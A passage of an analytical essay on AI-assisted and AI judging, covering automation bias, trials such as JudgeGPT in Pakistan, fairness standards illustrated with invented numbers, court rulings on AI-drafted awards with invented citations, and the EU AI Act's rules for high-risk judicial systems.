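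Worledge and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test on the assistant by replacing defendants' names with names typical of different races and sexes. The assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The test didn't include the students, so it can't show whether they followed the assistant more readily for some defendants than for others, which is the problem with the neutral score in the first example.

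*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial of a general assistant, in which 1,559 sitting trial judges in Pakistan were randomly assigned to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, a language model that searches Pakistani law, and training in using it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course. Training on the tool made judges use it four times as much. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

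The researchers found little change in how favorably judges wrote about Muslims or about men and women. That is reassuring about the judgments' language, but a judge can describe a woman respectfully and still wrongly rule against her. The appeal rate is also an imperfect measure of quality, because some people who lose unfairly can't afford to appeal. Judges mostly asked JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and improve their drafts, so the trial shows more about a research assistant than about a machine that recommends who should win. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and current models are far more capable.

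### Blind deference and frequent overrides

Lawyers often worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research on risk scores doesn't support this fear, and on the whole I think they are right. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment went against it in about a quarter of cases in Wisconsin and half in Utah.

But frequent overrides don't prove that judges are using the advice well. Most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases, so they ignored good advice and presumably followed some bad advice too. People can also defer heavily when their organization expects it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines American immigration officers, whose detention tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. The officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation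 to detain, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release, so changing the tool in effect changed the decisions.

Written advice may be harder to resist than a score. A judge who disagrees with a risk score of 5 can decide otherwise, but an arbitrator who disagrees with a finished draft has to rewrite it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Time pressure also seems to make people rely on AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists shifted their estimates toward an AI's by more than roughly 50%, the study's benchmark for a reasonable shift, and they shifted further when they had to hurry. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, though this could also lead them to ignore good advice.

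Fluent prose can also hide mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for members of the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. With access to legal sources, one model answered up to 88% of the test questions correctly, but the examiners found fundamental errors in the models' written judgments. They warned that such a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but an arbitrator who has found nothing wrong in fifty drafts may not read the next one carefully.

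The evidence from risk scores therefore applies only in part. It shows that judges don't automatically obey a machine and that their choices about when to obey can create or remove a bias, but not how often they would catch a mistake in a well-written draft. The Los Angeles students were good at catching mistakes, but they were checking dates and amounts against a file, and a quotation can't settle whether a delay was reasonable or a witness was honest.

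Advice that helps an arbitrator make fewer errors could also make her more biased. Suppose that without AI she decides 8 of 100 construction disputes wrongly, four in favor of contractors and four in favor of owners. An AI's drafts are wrong in 10 cases, always in favor of contractors, and she corrects six of them. If she makes no other mistakes, she gets four cases wrong instead of eight, but all four favor contractors. The arbitration provider couldn't detect this from her high rate of agreement with the drafts. It could withhold the draft in a random selection of cases and compare how often contractors win with and without it, though a shift of four percentage points would take thousands of cases to detect reliably.

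## Setting a standard an AI judge can meet

Suppose an arbitrator makes half as many mistakes when she uses an AI's drafts, but all of them favor contractors. She has become more accurate and more biased, so whether the drafts are an improvement depends on the standard she has to meet. A good standard is one that some judge could meet, an auditor could check, and nobody could pass while deciding cases badly. None of the six standards considered here meets all three conditions alone, though some work well together.

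### Two standards that no judge can meet

The strictest standard would require a judge to have no leanings at all. The philosopher Louise Antony argued in *Quine as Feminist* (1993) that no mind could meet it and still learn anything, because the evidence always fits too many theories. People learn because they start out preferring some explanations to others.

The same is true of a machine. Suppose it is given three yes-or-no facts about each claim, such as whether there was a written contract. The facts make eight types of claim, and there are 256 (2⁸) possible rules for which types should succeed. Once the machine has the right answers for six types, four rules still fit. Each of the two remaining types succeeds under two of these rules and fails under the other two, so a machine with no leaning toward any rule could only guess. To do better, it needs a leaning, such as a preference for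 rules that treat similar claims alike.

Antony thinks we have to find out which leanings lead us toward the truth and which lead us away. That test isn't enough for courts, because the law forbids some informative inferences and requires some leanings of its own. For example, a civil judge who finds both sides' stories equally likely normally has to rule against the claimant, who bears the burden of proof. Courts also accept that judges have backgrounds. In *Locabail* (2000), the English Court of Appeal said it couldn't imagine a sound objection based on a judge's religion, ethnic origin or sex.

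An imperfect judge also cannot satisfy every group measure of fairness when base rates differ, because the measures conflict. A more basic problem in small claims is that an auditor usually can't calculate a false positive rate, because nobody knows which claims deserved to fail. She can count how often landlords and tenants win, but equal win rates are weak evidence of fairness if landlords mostly sue when a tenant has plainly stopped paying.

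### Two standards that leave a lot out

An auditor can easily check whether a machine's decisions stay the same when she changes factors listed as irrelevant. A machine can pass this test, but it can do so by finding for the claimant every time, or while relying on a proxy that nobody thought to list.

The list has to fit the kind of claim, too. A buyer's age is irrelevant to whether a sofa arrived broken, but it matters if the seller wants to enforce the contract against a buyer who was 15. A developer who publishes one list for all cases has probably overlooked this.

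Calibration to a well-chosen outcome suits risk scores, especially when the outcome, such as a missed court date, doesn't depend on where the police patrol. For a contract ruling, the nearest substitute is what other judges would have decided. If a system is 90% confident in each of 200 draft rulings and a panel of judges agrees with 180 of them, its confidence matches the panel's decisions. But the system may share any bias the judges have in common. Appeal results are a worse substitute, since few people appeal a small claim and those who do have the time and money to do so.

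Calibration is also a weak standard. Like the bank that gave a whole neighborhood one score, a system that gives every tenant in a rental deposit dispute the same chance of winning can be perfectly calibrated.

### No worse on any measure and better on one

A more modest standard is to compare the AI judge with the human judges it would replace. The AI passes if it does at least as well as they do on every declared measure and better on at least one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 small claims.

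| | Human judges | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly allowed | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Claims wrongly refused | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Net errors in claimants' favor | 20 | 0 | −50 |

Machine A passes. Machine B fails because it wrongly refuses more claims than the human judges do. But the judges wrongly allow more claims than Machine B does, so they aren't better by this standard either. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial ordering because it puts some pairs in order and leaves others unranked.

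To rank Machine B against the human judges, somebody has to weigh one kind of error against the other. If a wrongly refused claim is *w* times as bad as a wrongly allowed one, the totals are:

human judges: 80 + 60*w*

Machine B: 40 + 90*w*

Machine B has the lower total if *w* is below 4/3, and the human judges do if it is above. These totals ignore the direction of the errors. If *w* is 1, Machine B does less harm than the judges, 130 against 140, but it is more biased. Its errors lean against claimants by 50, while the judges' errors lean toward them by 20.

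Declaring more measures makes the standard safer but less likely to produce a clear result. If two judges are equally good overall and the measures are unrelated, the chance that one judge wins on all *k* measures is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. That is 50% for two measures and about 6% for five. Real measures overlap, so the true chance is higher, but a vendor who declares 20 measures should expect to lose on a few.

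"No worse" also needs a tolerance. If a machine and a group of judges each decide 400 claims and get about 5% of them wrong, their error rates can easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance. The auditor should set the tolerance before she sees the results, and keep comparing new versions with the original human baseline. If she compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that are each one point worse could all pass, leaving the machine five points worse than when it started.

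The choice of baseline matters as much. A system that checks debt claims more carefully than a court attorney with four minutes per file has met a low standard, though that may still be the right comparison if the attorney is the alternative. And if human judges favor landlords by 10 points, a machine that favors them by 9 points meets the standard of being less biased than the judges, even though it is still badly biased.

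### Who should set the weights

The law already sets some weights. Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being valid. If she allows it, the chance of a wrongful award is 1 − *p*, and if she refuses it, the chance of a wrongful refusal is *p*. She should allow it when *pw* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*)

In common law countries, a civil claimant usually has to show that her case is more likely than not to be true. This puts the cutoff at 50%, so *w* is 1, and Machine B causes slightly less total harm than the human judges. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 90% sure, a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

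The standard of proof doesn't settle how much worse errors are when they all fall on one side, or how many extra errors a court should accept to reduce the influence of a tenant's nationality.

For public courts, the legislature has the best claim to decide, because the choice affects everyone and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. But legislatures write general rules and are unlikely to set a cutoff for deposit disputes, so courts will have to fill in the details. South African judges resolved at a 2026 conference that the judiciary should keep control over how courts develop, buy and use AI, according to the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026). That control would protect judicial independence, one of three principles Christoph Winter uses to assess AI judging, along with equal treatment and transparency. But a court with a long backlog has its own interest in clearing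 it, and may be too quick to approve a tool that would.

Arbitration depends on consent, and *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) points out that informed parties can agree to give AI a more substantive role. Two construction companies could reasonably choose a system that makes more errors but costs far less. The argument from consent is much weaker when a company has written the arbitration clause and its customers had to accept it to open an account.

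The developer has the weakest claim to set the weights, but if nobody else sets them, its choice of training examples and cutoffs will do so by default. A developer that earns most of its revenue from a few large companies also has a reason to prefer errors that favor those companies. At a minimum, developers should publish the weights they have built in, so that a legislature or court can overrule them.

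### What the law means by impartiality

The last candidate concerns procedure rather than results. An impartial judge has no stake in the case, hears both sides and gives reasons, and the losing party can appeal. An auditor can check most of this from the rules and the file. But a judge could hear both sides, decide by tossing a coin and then write respectable reasons for the result, and the file would not show how she had decided.

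Each requirement needs some adjustment for a machine. A language model has no money at stake, but its provider might. An appeal to the same model provides little independent review. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. On that view, a model's reasons are useful if they give the losing party something to argue against, even if they don't describe how the model reached its result. They are much less useful if they omit what actually influenced the result.

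Since *Porter v Magill* (2001), English courts have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, so nobody has to prove that the judge was actually biased. Other common law countries have similar tests. The underlying idea is older, and courts can apply it strictly. In 1923, the English High Court quashed a man's conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm that was acting against him over the same collision. The clerk had left the courtroom with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict, but they hadn't consulted him. By that reasoning, an AI assistant supplied by one party would be a problem even if the arbitrator ignored its draft.

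The legal test can put an audited system at a disadvantage. Suppose an audit finds that nationality shifts 1% of a system's decisions. An informed observer then has a specific reason to suspect the system of bias, but not to suspect a human arbitrator whom nobody has tested and who may be more biased. If courts treated the untested arbitrator as unbiased, providers would learn not to run audits. It would make more sense to tell the observer how much nationality shifts human decisions too, but the test isn't comparative. A party who objects to a biased machine may not care that the average human is more biased, and a court might agree.

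### Rulings on who made the decision

In 2026, courts were mainly concerned with whether a human had decided the case. The Quebec judgment that Sookman (2026) largely reproduces in translation set aside an arbitrator's award upholding a time limit in a contract. Every article and case the arbitrator relied on turned out not to exist. The court inferred that he had delegated the decision to AI and failed to check the result, and it ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

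Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. The ruling's reach is limited because, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the use of AI was not in itself the issue. The court said the result could be different if an arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a less important point.

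The invented citations were also the only evidence of delegation. As models invent fewer cases, courts will need some other way to detect it.

The High Court of South Africa faced a similar problem in *FJL v TGO*, in which a father wanted to move his children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge had ordered that they stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The judgment contained about a dozen wrong or garbled citations, including one to a case that doesn't exist. Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, did not find that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, that would have infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case. She then considered the question anew and reached the same result as the acting judge.

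Milo calls her opinion the leading discussion of the subject in the common law world, and it may be, but it is one judge's view on a point the court didn't have to decide. The Supreme Court of India went further. In a ruling that Opperman quotes, it held that a decision containing even a trace of invented precedent is no decision at all, whether or not the invention affected the result. The Quebec court, by contrast, considered how much the invented cases had mattered.

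American judges have some protection from lawsuits that accuse them of delegating rulings to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court in Nevada rejected the argument that a state judge loses her immunity by leaving a ruling entirely to AI. The court didn't decide whether she had done so or whether the law would allow it.

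The objection to delegation would apply equally to an unbiased machine. An AI judge could beat the human baseline on every measure and still be unable to make a valid decision, because the parties are entitled to a decision by a human. Human assistants have raised the same question. Milo describes drafting an award in 1999 as an arbitrator's assistant. The losing company challenged the award, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed that Milo would do substantive work. The court said the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". That is a sensible question to ask about AI drafts too, but it concerns the arbitrator's thinking, and agreement with a draft doesn't show whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

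### The European Union's rules and timetable

The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps courts interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Developers may sell such systems if they meet demanding requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. *Recital 61*, in the Act's preamble, gives potential bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. In the copy that the German data protection firm DATUREX provides, the recital adds that the final decision must remain a human activity. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding.

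The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. AI used in arbitration usually does because an award binds the parties, while AI used in mediation usually doesn't, according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). A party's lawyer can use AI to write a brief without triggering the high-risk rules. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives a system that drafts small-claims decisions as an example of high-risk AI and says no exception applies to it. A system that only transcribes hearings isn't high-risk.

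The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27 according to COBALT, postponed the requirements for this category until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private arbitration provider could apparently keep an older system outside the rules as long as it makes no major changes to the design.

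The same amendment should make audits easier. It lets more of the organizations that develop or use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, a court often can't tell whether its system treats ethnic groups differently. But the Act sets neither a numerical limit on bias nor a human baseline, so a provider could meet all the requirements without showing that its system is less biased than a human judge.

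### Seeming fair and being less biased

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how fair people think AI judging is. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who looked at an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

People thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair than the human's. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

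These ratings aren't evidence about bias, because the experiments varied who made the decision and how carefully, but not how often the decisions were wrong. Suppose an algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 10 of 100 defendants, and a reviewer spends a minute on each file and approves every recommendation. The same 10 people go to jail, but the public now thinks the process is as fair as a human judge's. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

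The differences between participants support the same conclusion. A procedure's error rates don't depend on who rates it, so if two groups rate it differently, at least part of the rating must come from something else, perhaps their past experience of courts or technology. The law's fair-minded observer is supposed to avoid this problem by being informed, whereas survey participants know only what is in the description.

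Perceived fairness still matters because people who distrust a court may avoid it or ignore its orders. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* argues that using AI to decide cases can damage perceptions of procedural fairness. That could happen even if the AI were less biased than the judges it replaced, so a court should measure both bias and perceived fairness and report them separately.

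### A specimen claim

A workable standard combines several of the candidates. The AI judge should do no worse than a stated human baseline on any declared measure and better on at least one. The measures should include a test with a list of irrelevant factors, and the procedure should be impartial. The example below uses invented numbers to apply this standard to an imaginary arbitration system that drafts decisions in disputes over rental deposits of up to $5,000. A human arbitrator reviews and signs each decision, and either side can appeal to a court.

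The claim reads: "In deposit disputes of up to $5,000 in this state, arbitrators who review the system's drafts wrongly refuse fewer tenants than arbitrators working alone, and are no worse at avoiding wrongful awards, within three percentage points."

| Part of the claim | What the provider states |
|---|---|
| Norm | The state's deposit law, as three retired judges applied it to each file without seeing anyone else's decision |
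| Cases | 2,000 disputes chosen at random from those that closed in 2025 |
| Human baseline | 20 arbitrators working alone, in their usual time, compared with 20 others who had the drafts, with random assignment to the two groups |
| Measures | Wrongful refusals, wrongful awards, and the effect of giving the tenant a foreign name |
| Tolerance | Three percentage points, fixed before the test |

The retired judges were unanimous on 1,800 files. They found that the landlord owed the tenant money in 1,000 of these and nothing in the other 800.

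| Result | Arbitrators alone | Arbitrators with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants wrongly refused, of 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |
| Tenants wrongly given money, of 800 | 64 (8%) | 60 (7.5%) |
| Net errors against tenants, of 1,800 | 36 (2%) | 0 |
| Extra losses for tenants with foreign names | 5 points | 1 point (drafts only) |

Wrongful refusals fell by four points, with a margin of error of about 2.4, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The difference in wrongful awards is half a point, with a margin of about 2.6, so the arbitrators with drafts could be about two points worse on this measure, which is within the tolerance. Their errors also no longer lean against tenants, so the provider can say the drafts reduced a bias as well as the number of mistakes.

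The provider can't yet say the same about names. The system decided every file under both names, but each arbitrator saw a file under only one, so the 5-point figure comes from comparing different files and could be off by more than four points. The test also covered only the drafts, not whether arbitrators accept them more readily for some tenants than for others.

The test has other gaps. The margins of error are calculated as if every file were independent, but with only 20 arbitrators in each group, a few unusually strict ones could change the results. The retired judges may share a bias, which the test would count as correct. They disagreed on 200 files, where an arbitrator's leanings probably matter most. The results don't cover other states, unpaid rent, or versions of the system released after the test. Each new version would need a new test, and if each retired judge spends ten minutes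 on a file, their part alone takes 1,000 hours.
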